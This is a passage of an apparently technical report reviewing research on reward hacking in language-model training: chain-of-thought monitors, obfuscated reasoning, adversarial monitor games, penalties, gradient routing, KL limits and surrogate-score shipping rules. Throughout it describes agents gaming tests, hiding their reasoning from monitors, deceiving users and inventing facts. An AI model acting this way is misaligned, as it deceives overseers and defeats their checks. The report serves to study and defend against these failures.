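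All six runs with the early-answer monitors ended with a median score of zero, but the hacking share ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. In three of the six, the agent satisfied the monitor and kept the exploit. Only the hidden tests identified these runs, since the average scores were misleading too. With the one-cut monitor, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two.

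The probe failed for a different reason. In the offline test it read the model's activations at the end of the code, but during training it read them slightly later, after an added question about whether the model had been truthful. At that position its score was near zero from the first recorded step, so the agent had almost nothing to learn from. Because of this set-up fault, the result does not show whether a properly placed probe would have worked.

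The early-answer penalty also made a low score easy to reach. It applied only to runs that scored above their GRPO group's average, so it always pushed the score down without setting a target. This explains the zeros, but not why a score of zero accompanied such different behaviour.

Three runs per monitor show that both outcomes can occur, but are too few to estimate how often or to say which monitor is better. The study covers one small model in one environment, with only a weak penalty for moving away from the original policy. The early-answer monitors also depend on an exploit being available at the start of the reasoning, and many exploits aren't available that early. The result still gives developers a reason to distrust offline accuracy, which can become outdated during training, like any score fitted to old runs.

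### Pressure without a score on the reasoning

A developer might conclude that it is enough to hide the reasoning from the evaluator and score only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, shows that this can also produce reasoning that conceals bad behaviour. It identifies two mechanisms:

- A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too.
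- Later text depends on earlier text, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely. Training then reinforces the reasoning along with the output.

The second mechanism arises because the policy gradient applies a run's score to its reasoning as well as its output. Suppose an agent states its doubts in half its runs and leaves them out of the other half. An evaluator that sees only the output approves 60% of the runs that state doubts and 90% of those that don't. The average score is 0.75, so runs without stated doubts have an average advantage of +0.15 and runs with them have −0.15, even though the evaluator never read the reasoning.

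The paper introduces two mitigations, one for each mechanism. Compared with ordinary training, they improved the trade-off between monitorability and task performance.

An output score can also weaken the evidence in the reasoning simply by rewarding the wrong thing. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one on a reward that matched the stated task and the other on a reward that contradicted it. They used three open models and three tasks:

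- The prompt sets a word limit, but the faulty reward pays for exceeding it.
- The prompt asks for a comparison of two responses that people liked equally, but the faulty reward favours whichever came from Google's Gemini.
- The prompt asks for correct code, but the faulty reward pays only for code that passes some of the ten tests and fails others.

No reward depended on the reasoning. Models trained on the faulty rewards hacked in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that received the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacking runs. A stronger monitor did slightly better than a weaker one on two tasks but not on the comparison task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias towards Gemini.

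The 18% measures how much the reasoning revealed, because the monitor did not see the outputs. A monitor with the full trace might have caught far more, since a program could have caught every overlong answer by counting words. Average monitorability remained low when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so the result did not depend on the contradiction between prompt and reward.

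They also made the reasoning more informative. A language model compared outputs that had received different rewards and described what the reward seemed to favour. They then retrained the model from the start, with this description in the prompt for half the runs, but updated its weights as if the description had not been there. The monitor now caught 85% of the hacking runs. The models still hacked in 79% of runs, so the method mainly made hacking visible. It also caused false alarms, especially for control models on the comparison task.

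### When a reward on reasoning might help

Baker and colleagues' results support limited use of the monitor's verdict, because the agent improved early in training without cheating more. But they knew when the improvement ended only because they had built tasks in which a program could detect cheating. A developer needs a reliable check of this kind to know when to stop, but having one reduces the need for the monitor's verdict.

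A reward can also encourage disclosure. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) created pairs of prompts with and without an intervention, such as an extra piece of evidence, a suggested answer or pressure to deceive. They trained models to describe in their reasoning how they had used or rejected the intervention. The first of three methods was reinforcement learning with rewards from language models that judged the reasoning and the answer separately. The other two trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had received extra guidance. All three generally improved measured monitorability across several models and monitors.

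Measuring such an improvement is difficult, because an agent might have given the same answer without the intervention. Let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities of the answer in question with and without it, and let ρ = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. If the monitor detects the intervention's role in a share s of the cases with that answer, Fu and colleagues prove that its detection rate r, on answers the intervention really caused, satisfies

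max(0, (s + ρ − 1)/ρ) ≤ r ≤ min(1, s/ρ)

For example, suppose a hint raises the frequency of an answer from 40% to 80%, and the monitor detects the hint's role in 60% of those answers. Then ρ is 0.5, and the true detection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. A common measure of monitorability uses only the upper limit. After one kind of training, a small Qwen model's monitorability on one task rose by 12.45 points when Fu and colleagues used the upper limit, but fell by 6.22 points when they used the lower one. The range shrinks to a single value when the answer never occurs without the intervention.

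In Baker and colleagues' experiment, an agent lost its reward if it wrote openly about its plan to cheat, whereas Fu and colleagues rewarded models for revealing what had influenced them. According to related work by Kaufmann and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Tao, when a reward on reasoning conflicts with the reward on outcomes, training can preserve the unwanted behaviour while the model stops discussing it.

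Rewarding disclosure therefore seems safer than penalising suspicious thoughts, but it works best when developers know what the reasoning should disclose. Fu and colleagues knew this because they had inserted the interventions. With an unanticipated hack, a developer has no correct account to compare with the text, so a judge may reward a confession or explanation that is merely plausible, which brings back the original problem.

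Developers who leave the reasoning unscored may have to accept a less capable agent or more expensive runs to keep the reasoning useful as evidence. Baker and colleagues call this the monitorability tax. In an example from OpenAI, a smaller model that reasons for longer is about as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power.

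For agents that can do serious damage, the evidence favours not training on the monitor's verdict. Such training may improve behaviour somewhat, but the developer can then no longer treat a clean chain of thought as independent evidence of good behaviour. Even without this training, monitoring can create some pressure towards hacks that the monitor misses. If developers fix only the flaws it reveals, those hacks remain available and may become more common. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this effect. They also warn about penalising long reasoning, and about showing the reasoning to users whose preferences then feed into training.

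### Current practice

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations described this kind of monitoring as a "new and fragile" opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues). Korbak, Carroll and Baker state that OpenAI has since committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also planned to report how well its models can control what appears in their reasoning, as an early warning that they might become able to hide their reasoning. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets that OpenAI uses to measure monitorability in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

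In two of OpenAI's largest training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little, which is fairly reassuring. OpenAI notes that these are only two cases and that much larger runs could have a different effect.

Developers have also broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case at OpenAI, where a new automated check detected some graders that had read the reasoning they were supposed to ignore. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Redwood Research, this error went unnoticed for a long time, and a separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

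OpenAI found no easily measurable effect of the reasoning on the graders' scores, and its monitorability measure stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's reviewer considered this enough to remove about 80% of the added concern about the affected models. The remaining concern is that the measure might miss changes in rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected runs and the grader marked those runs down, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

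In that scenario, the pressure would affect 0.1% of 1.5% of runs, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. It argues that even this small share could amount to more training than most published experiments on the subject have used. The corrected figure weakens that argument, but whether it still holds is unclear because OpenAI does not publish the size of its training runs.

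Outsiders could judge such incidents better if developers published more. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that they disclose an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, so that readers can find the earliest one that fails. Redwood Research's reviewer also warns against concentrating only on accidental grading, because rewards on outputs and training on text from earlier models may plausibly do more to make reasoning unreliable.

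## Changing what is rewarded during training

Leaving an agent's reasoning unscored preserves evidence of reward hacking, but the agent can still earn a high score by hacking. To change that, developers can alter the evaluator, how they treat runs that a monitor flags, which weights each run updates, or how far they optimise.

### A monitor that trains alongside the agent

Li and colleagues train a monitor and an agent against each other. The agent produces a trace τ and receives the usual score for its visible part o. The monitor reads the whole trace and writes a critique k, which either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that there is none. A verifier, whose weights stay fixed, checks the critique against the trace and gives it a value V. A perfect verifier would apply this rule, where c is a fixed unit of reward:

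- +c if the critique correctly exposes a deception
- 0 if the critique correctly reports that there is none
- −c otherwise, for example for a false accusation or a missed deception

The average payoffs are

monitor: J_M = E[V(τ, o, k)]

agent: J_A = E[R_obs(o) − λV(τ, o, k)]

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In their experiments, Li and colleagues count only positive values of V against the agent, so a failed accusation doesn't earn it a bonus.

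To see how large the penalty must be, compare a deceptive policy π with an honest policy π* that has the highest true worth. Since J_obs = J + Δ, the agent does better with π* if

λ · E[V] > [J(π) − J(π*)] + [Δ(π) − Δ(π*)]

The first bracket is never positive, because no policy is worth more than π*. The penalty is therefore large enough if it exceeds the second bracket, which is what the agent gains from evaluation error. Li and colleagues prove that if this holds for every deceptive policy and the verifier is perfect, every equilibrium of the game has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. In the coding example, special-casing the tests raised the evaluation error by 1.0 but the score by only 0.2. A penalty above 1.0 meets the theorem's condition, although any penalty above 0.2 would make the real fix more rewarding.

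This condition is demanding because it must hold for every deceptive policy. Suppose an agent deceives in one run in a thousand and otherwise submits honest work with faults that the evaluator overlooks. Its average penalty is tiny, but its gain from evaluation error may be large. No fixed λ covers all such agents, so the theorem applies only where honest mistakes bring no such gain. Although the game removes the reward for deception, it still rewards honest work that looks better than it is.

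Real verifiers also make mistakes. Let ε be the largest difference, over all traces and critiques, between the verifier's average value and the correct one. On an honest trace, an accurate critique should get 0 and a false accusation −c. Errors can lower the first value by ε and raise the second by ε, leaving a difference of c − 2ε. An accurate critique is therefore guaranteed to score higher only if ε is below c/2. With c = 1 and ε = 0.6, an accurate critique might get −0.6 and a false accusation −0.4, so training could teach the monitor to invent accusations. On a deceptive trace the correct values are c and −c, so the margin is wider.

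Li and colleagues tested the game on three tasks with small open models of four and eight billion parameters. In a role-playing task, a user questions an agent that has a hidden motive or has made a mistake that only it knows about. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions and can access a forbidden source of correct answers. In WebShop, it buys products and can take shortcuts with two restricted tools. Training started from agents that ordinary reinforcement learning had already made deceptive. A success counts as honest if the agent completes the task without using the forbidden source or tools.

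| Agent | Training | Deceptive replies, role-playing | Honest successes, SearchQA | Honest successes, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | Ordinary | 93.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Game, monitor not trained | 60.4% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| | Full game | 6.3% | 38.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 76.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| | Game, monitor not trained | 22.4% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| | Full game | 9.4% | 46.8% | 79.7% |
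| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Game, monitor not trained | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| | Full game | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

Training the monitor made the results much more consistent. When the monitor was not trained, Qwen3-8B nearly matched the full game's results on WebShop but deceived the user in nearly every role-playing conversation. A three-billion-parameter monitor supervised Qwen3-8B about as well as one the same size as the agent.

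The evidence that the verifier was accurate enough is weaker. Li and colleagues estimate ε at 0.18c for their main verifier and 0.49c for the weakest of the three models they tried. But they calculated these figures from average error rates, whereas the theorem concerns the worst case. A verifier that rejects only 9% of valid accusations might still reject every accusation about one kind of deception, and the agent could learn to deceive in that way. The forbidden tools also leave a plain record in the trace, but if a log omits a side effect, the monitor has no evidence to cite and the agent receives no penalty.

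### Penalising or dropping flagged runs

Developers who have a fixed monitor can choose how strongly its verdicts affect training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared several options on Qwen3-4B, with ten training runs per setting. The main task was to solve programming problems where the model could also overwrite the test function. The monitors were LLM judges and probes on the model's activations. Both assessed the model's output, since the model wrote no separate reasoning.

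| Treatment of flagged runs | Rule | Result on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive penalty | Subtract an amount proportional to the monitor's score | Strongest suppression overall, but 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers when the penalty had double weight |
| Thresholded penalty | Subtract a fixed amount if the monitor's score passes a threshold | Intermediate |
| Screening | Leave the run out of the update | Weakest suppression overall; prevented the model from shifting its activations away from a probe, but some runs still hacked; no benefit with a judge |

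The ranking follows how much of the reward comes from the monitor. Raising the penalty's weight or lowering the flagging threshold also suppressed more hacking. But when the monitor dominates the reward, the model may mainly learn to satisfy the monitor. The best treatment therefore depends on the monitor. Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the monitor is a probe. They also recommend a low flagging threshold for any monitor, even though it causes more false alarms.

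A small calculation shows when a penalty works. On the programming task, a correct solution earns 3 points and code that compiles earns 0.5, so a successful hack earns 3.5. The standard penalty is 3 points. If a monitor is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, a hack earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

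so honest work pays better. At a success rate of 20%, the two would be equal, and 20% is roughly where the model started on the standard problems. Easier problems make honest work more rewarding, and Wong and colleagues found that they help even without a monitor. On a set where the model initially solved 49% of problems, 60% of the unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking, compared with all of them on the standard set.

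The calculation assumes random errors, but real monitors make systematic ones. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were 70% and 90% accurate and made random errors. In training, these did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. A model cannot learn to exploit errors that follow no pattern. Several LLM judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it during training.

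Wong and colleagues then combined their recommendations in two other tasks. In one, a medical chat, the reward partly favoured agreement with the patient's own diagnosis, even when that diagnosis was wrong. An improved probe and an improved judge each cut this reward hacking by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe but did not fall with the judge.

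In the other task, the model writes short biographies for a reward that overvalues detail, and it learns to invent facts. The improved judge cut hacking by 86 percentage points, and the improved probe cut it by only 9. After training with the judge, a fact-checking model still found support for only 32% of the claims in a typical biography, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% after training on a balanced reward. A biography counted as hacking only if it was very detailed and less than 20% of its claims were supported, so the hacking rate could fall to almost zero while most claims remained unsupported.

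Wong and colleagues conclude that no treatment fully stopped hacking without reducing performance. They studied one small model, and knowing the loopholes in advance helped them choose thresholds.

### Sending flagged updates to removable weights

Penalties and screening stop the model from learning the hacks that a monitor detects, but hacks it misses still earn full reward. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor to decide which weights a run may update. They freeze the original model and add two sets of new weights, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter.

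| Run | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Target task, not flagged | Updated | Updated |
| Target task, flagged | Not updated | Updated at double strength |
| Separate "anchor" task that offers no hacks | Updated | Switched off |

After training, the developers remove the forget adapter, which ideally also removes the hacking. The anchor task keeps the model usable without that adapter. The double strength compensates for the retain adapter's missing update. Without it, flagged behaviour would be reinforced less than other behaviour, and the monitor would again act as a hidden penalty.

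The main test used Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model submits a solution and the test that checks it. The model could hack this task in three ways, and the monitor detected only one. After training with a penalty for flagged runs, the model never used the detected hack but used an undetected one in about 26% of runs. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was not hacking.

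With gradient routing, the model used the detected hack in up to 38% of runs while both adapters were active. After Ward and colleagues removed the forget adapter, it hacked in 1.6% of runs, compared with 4.7% before training. In a version of the task that offered no hacks, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Routing was necessary for the drop in hacking, because a model trained with the same two adapters but without routing still hacked in about 22% of runs after one was removed.

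Part of the explanation may be that a model that already earns full reward from a detected hack gains little by finding another. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the method also helped in some tasks where the model kept using undetected hacks throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter may also absorb what the model learns from those hacks, but they have little evidence for this.

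The method has several drawbacks. Unflagged runs update both adapters, so some of what the model learns about the real task may be stored in the forget adapter and lost when that adapter is removed. When Ward and colleagues tested the model on four variants of other coding tasks, removing the adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 points. The model often does worse on the target task than a model trained with a penalty. If the full model starts to hack in every run, the retain adapter has no honest solutions to learn from. Performance can also depend on the anchor task. In six toy tasks with a very small model, leaving out the anchor task reduced performance to almost zero in two tasks and below the untrained level in a third.

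Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties fail, so the 26% does not show how often this happens in practice. Their reinforcement learning experiments involved only single replies. For longer agent runs, they instead trained Qwen3-32B to imitate stored traces. When prompted to cheat on 99 coding tasks, the resulting model never did, whereas a model trained only on honest traces cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods had similarly low cheating rates. Each result came from a single training run.

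### Limiting the distance from the original policy

Developers can also leave the evaluator alone and limit how far the agent moves towards a high score. The usual method is to subtract a KL penalty from the score:

maximise J_obs(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a reference policy, normally the agent before this stage of training, and β is the strength of the penalty. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, developers estimate the penalty token by token as β times the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities. A token that is twice as likely under the new policy as under π_ref adds about 0.69β to the penalty.

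When the policy alone determines the output, the best policy under this objective has an exact form, which *GARDO* (2025) uses to analyse reward hacking in image generators. In this report's notation it is

π(τ) = π_ref(τ) · exp(R_obs(O(τ))/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If two traces were equally likely at the start, only their scores determine which becomes more likely. The table applies the formula to the earlier coding agent, with test results as the score.

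| β | Real fix | Average score J_obs | True worth J | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't affect whether the policy moves in a good direction. Here any amount of training makes the agent worse, so the penalty only limits the damage.

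The best policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, so β times its KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed its gain in score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most 1/β. When evaluation errors also have a limited range, the earlier inequality between error and KL divergence limits how much the evaluation error can grow.

A strong penalty also blocks real improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that keeping the agent close to a poor reference policy limits how good it can become, while a weak penalty leaves it free to exploit the score. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training was already reducing the share of hacks, but raising β to 0.3 cancelled that reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty holds the share of hacks among the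 answers the evaluator accepts at its original level, so it helps only if training would otherwise increase that share.

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. In theory, k stages with strength β lead to the same policy as one stage with strength β/k, because each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(R_obs/β). But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that training with resets reached a significantly higher true reward than a single stage, at a similar surrogate reward. The paper attributes the difference to the path training takes, which the formula for the final policy does not include.

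### Stopping early

If true worth rises and then falls during training, a developer could stop at the peak, but the peak is hard to find. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training on a fixed automatic check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. In one simulation, they varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start of training. When the share was 10%, correctness rose throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The score rose in all three cases, so a rising score did not show when to stop.

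Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot in general be used to distinguish such cases, even if it includes every answer, verdict and gradient. Suppose all accepted answers are correct in one world and some are wrong in another. If the check gives the same verdicts in both, training proceeds identically and leaves the same record, so an alarm based only on the record would go off equally often in both. The proof assumes that the developer has no other information about which answers are correct.

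They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a check that covered only the last two digits. By the end of training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the answers were correct. Auditing is easy in this task because a program can compare all the digits.

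### Approving steps without rewarding their effects

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for its effect on later scores. This allows an agent to learn to prepare a hack in one step and benefit from it in another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this connection. Their agent chooses each step to maximise

rₜ + approvalₜ

where rₜ is the immediate reward for step t and approvalₜ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. An ordinary agent would instead maximise the sum of rₜ and all later rewards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that seem sensible to the overseer in advance.

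In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.8, and that the code then earns 0.6 under thorough tests and 1.0 under trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.8 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. *MONA* leaves the code's reward out when rewarding the tests, so both choices earn 0.8 and training favours neither. Farquhar and colleagues found that the ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. The *MONA* agent had a lower measured reward but did better on held-out tests.

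In a second experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. By the end of training, neither the ordinary agent nor the *MONA* agent triggered the monitor, but the ordinary agent's decisions still depended on nationality. The *MONA* agent did not use nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

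The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model complete the loan task and used its result as the approval for the summary. The hacking returned because the summary again earned more if it influenced the later decision.

Imperfect approval can still be useful. In a simple grid world, Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. With noisy approval, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, but if it looked too far ahead, it learned to hack. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some distances in between.

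*MONA* does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, the agent could still write code that returned the expected answers to its own tests. The agent can also earn reward by making a step look more promising to the overseer than it is, so the steps must be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

An agent trained with *MONA* will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. They proposed *MONA* for future agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

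## Testing whether a surrogate can be trusted

After changing an agent's weights or prompt, developers have to decide whether to release the new version. The most direct evidence comes from an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. But A/B tests take days and need many users, so developers would like to decide from an offline score, which they can compute before anyone uses the new version.

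*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) separates four claims about a surrogate score. The table applies these claims to a customer support agent whose replies an LLM judge marks as right or wrong.

| Level | The claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge marks single replies as people would | Human labels on the same replies |
| System | The score ranks different models as people would | Benchmark results compared with people's preferences |
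| User | Within one experiment, the score accounts for how each user fares | Score and outcome for the same users |
| Change | Changes that raise the score also raise the share of problems solved | Many past changes with both an offline score and an A/B test |

A release decision depends on whether a change in the surrogate score reflects a change in true worth. When policy π₁ replaces π₀, the score changes by the change in true worth plus the change in evaluation error, Δ(π₁) − Δ(π₀). A judge that agrees with people on 95% of replies can still mislead a team if the policy change mostly affects the other 5%.

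### Why a good predictor can be a bad surrogate

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago. A trial that waits for deaths is slow and expensive, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard: a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. Prentice's criterion is, in simplified form,

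P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate must help predict a patient's outcome, and once you know its value, also knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction.

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved heart drugs. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack die of cardiac causes almost four times as often as those without them, and three new drugs suppressed the irregular beats. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that more than 200,000 people a year eventually took these drugs in the United States before anyone had tested whether they prevented deaths. When a trial tested this, 63 patients died on two of the drugs, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. Fleming and DeMets conclude that a measure's correlation with an outcome is not enough to make it a valid surrogate for that outcome.

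The extreme case is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The heart drugs probably did harm by a route that bypassed the surrogate, which violates Prentice's criterion. But according to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), the paradox can occur even when the criterion holds.

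In an invented example, a support agent's replies are scored 0, 5 or 10. Replies that score 0 solve the user's problem 10% of the time, those that score 5 solve it 80% of the time, and those that score 10 solve it 70% of the time. These rates are the same for the old and new versions of the agent. The old version scores 0 on 30% of replies and 5 on the rest, while the new one scores 0 on half and 10 on the other half. The average score rises from 3.5 to 5 even though more replies score 0, and the share of problems solved falls from 59% to 40%. Prentice's criterion still holds exactly, because the chance of solving the problem depends only on the score, and high scores do go with solved problems overall.

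The criterion also applies to only one experiment at a time. Schultzberg constructs a set of experiments that all meet it, because the treatment affects the outcome only through the score. A higher score helps users in half of the experiments and harms them in the other half, so how much a new change raises the score can't be used to tell whether it will help users. A score can also fail the criterion for individual users even though its average change equals the outcome's in every experiment. This happens if the score and the outcome each measure the same improvement with separate noise.

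In cancer research, a surrogate can predict how patients will do without predicting how well treatments work. Some breast cancer patients have no detectable tumour left after drug treatment before surgery. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which these patients relapsed or died at 44% of the rate of the others. But across the trials, a treatment's effect on how many patients had no detectable tumour explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death (R² = 0.03). Survival without recurrence was a much better surrogate in trials of drugs for one type of breast cancer, with an R² of 0.85 for effects on overall survival.

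Buyse and colleagues give three reasons for such gaps, and each has a counterpart in agents:

- The treatment may affect survival directly. A new prompt may likewise make replies more accurate but so slow that users leave.
- Some patients are healthier to begin with and do well on both measures. Easy support requests produce both high-scoring replies and solved problems, so the two correlate across users even if raising the score solves nothing.
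- Doctors react to the surrogate, for example by giving stronger drugs to patients who respond poorly. A company that passes low-scoring conversations to human staff weakens the link between score and outcome in the same way.

### A rule for shipping, rejecting or testing

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, turns the claim about changes into a decision rule. A team collects past changes of one kind, such as prompt revisions, that have both an offline result and an A/B test. It uses them to estimate how well changes in the score predict changes in the online outcome. For each new change, it then calculates the probability that the online effect is zero or negative, given the measured change in score. If this probability is low enough, the team ships the change without an A/B test. If a positive effect is equally unlikely, it rejects the change. It runs A/B tests on the remaining changes.

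The running example is a support agent, and its numbers are illustrative. The online outcome is the share of requests the agent solves without handing the user to a person or hearing from the user again within seven days. All effects are in percentage points.

| | Change in score | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average true effect | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Variance of true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance of measurement error | 1 | 0.09 |

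The true R² is 0.6, so the covariance of the two effects is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09), or 0.465. Measurement error inflates both variances, from 4 to 5 and from 0.09 to 0.18, but leaves the covariance alone as long as the two errors are unrelated. The R² that the team observes is therefore

0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

Multiplying 0.6 by the share of each variance that is not due to error, 0.8 and 0.5, gives the same result, 0.24. A team that saw 0.24 might abandon a useful score. It can recover the 0.6 by subtracting the known error variances, but the corrected value is uncertain when the number of past changes is limited. In simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the corrected value was typically off by 0.17.

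To use the rule on a new change, write x for its measured effect on the score. Under Schultzberg's assumption that true effects and errors follow normal distributions, the expected online effect is

m(x) = 0.05 + (0.465/5)(x − 0.5)

The online effects of changes with the same x vary around m(x) with variance 0.09 − 0.465²/5 = 0.0468, a standard deviation of 0.216. To keep the probability of a harmful or useless change at 5% or less, m(x) must be at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or 0.356. To reject a change with the same confidence, m(x) must be at most −0.356. Solving for x gives

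ship if x ≥ 0.5 + (0.356 − 0.05)/0.093 ≈ +3.8

reject if x ≤ 0.5 − (0.356 + 0.05)/0.093 ≈ −3.9

These thresholds are arithmetic from Schultzberg's formula and example, not measurements of a real product. Between them, the team runs an A/B test.

Most changes fall between them. The table keeps the 5% limit and varies only the strength of the relationship.

| True R² | Ship at or above | Shipped | Rejected | Left for A/B tests |
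|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +6.28 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | +3.79 | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.9 | +2.35 | 20.3% | 11.1% | 68.6% |

Even a score that explains 90% of the variation in online effects would let the team skip only about a third of its A/B tests. This is partly because most changes in this example have small effects, and the sign of a small effect is hard to predict.

The 5% limit also assumes the team knows the averages and variances exactly. When Schultzberg estimated them from 200 simulated changes, an average of 3.0% of shipped changes were harmful or useless, but the share exceeded 5% for 13% of the simulated teams. Some other violations of the assumptions raised the share more. In one simulation with a 10% limit, one change in five came from a group with a weaker link between score and outcome. The team estimated the overall R² almost correctly, at 0.34, yet 26% of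 the changes it shipped failed to help.

Mixing different kinds of change can even make score and outcome look related when they are unrelated within each kind. Suppose that prompt revisions lower both score and outcome by 3 units on average, model upgrades raise both by 3, and within each group the two effects are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. Pooling the groups gives an R² of 0.81, because both effects depend on which group a change belongs to. The score is still no help in choosing which prompt revision to ship. For the same reason, a benchmark that correctly ranks a weak model below a strong one may be of little use for comparing two versions of the same agent.

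### What past launches show

Schultzberg also applied the rule to public data from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for each article on its readers. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 headline changes. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the online outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Measurement error lowered the observed R² to about two thirds of its true value, but even the corrected value was only 0.023. With a 10% error limit, the shipping threshold was 134 points, but the rating could change by at most 100, so the rule sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

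Shipping no changes was the right result, because the score did not predict the outcome. This is unsurprising, since the judge gave higher scores to headlines that did not withhold the point of the article, while headlines that withhold it may get more clicks. The Upworthy test supports the claim that the rule blocks changes when the evidence is weak. It cannot show whether the changes the rule allows are safe, because the rule allowed none.

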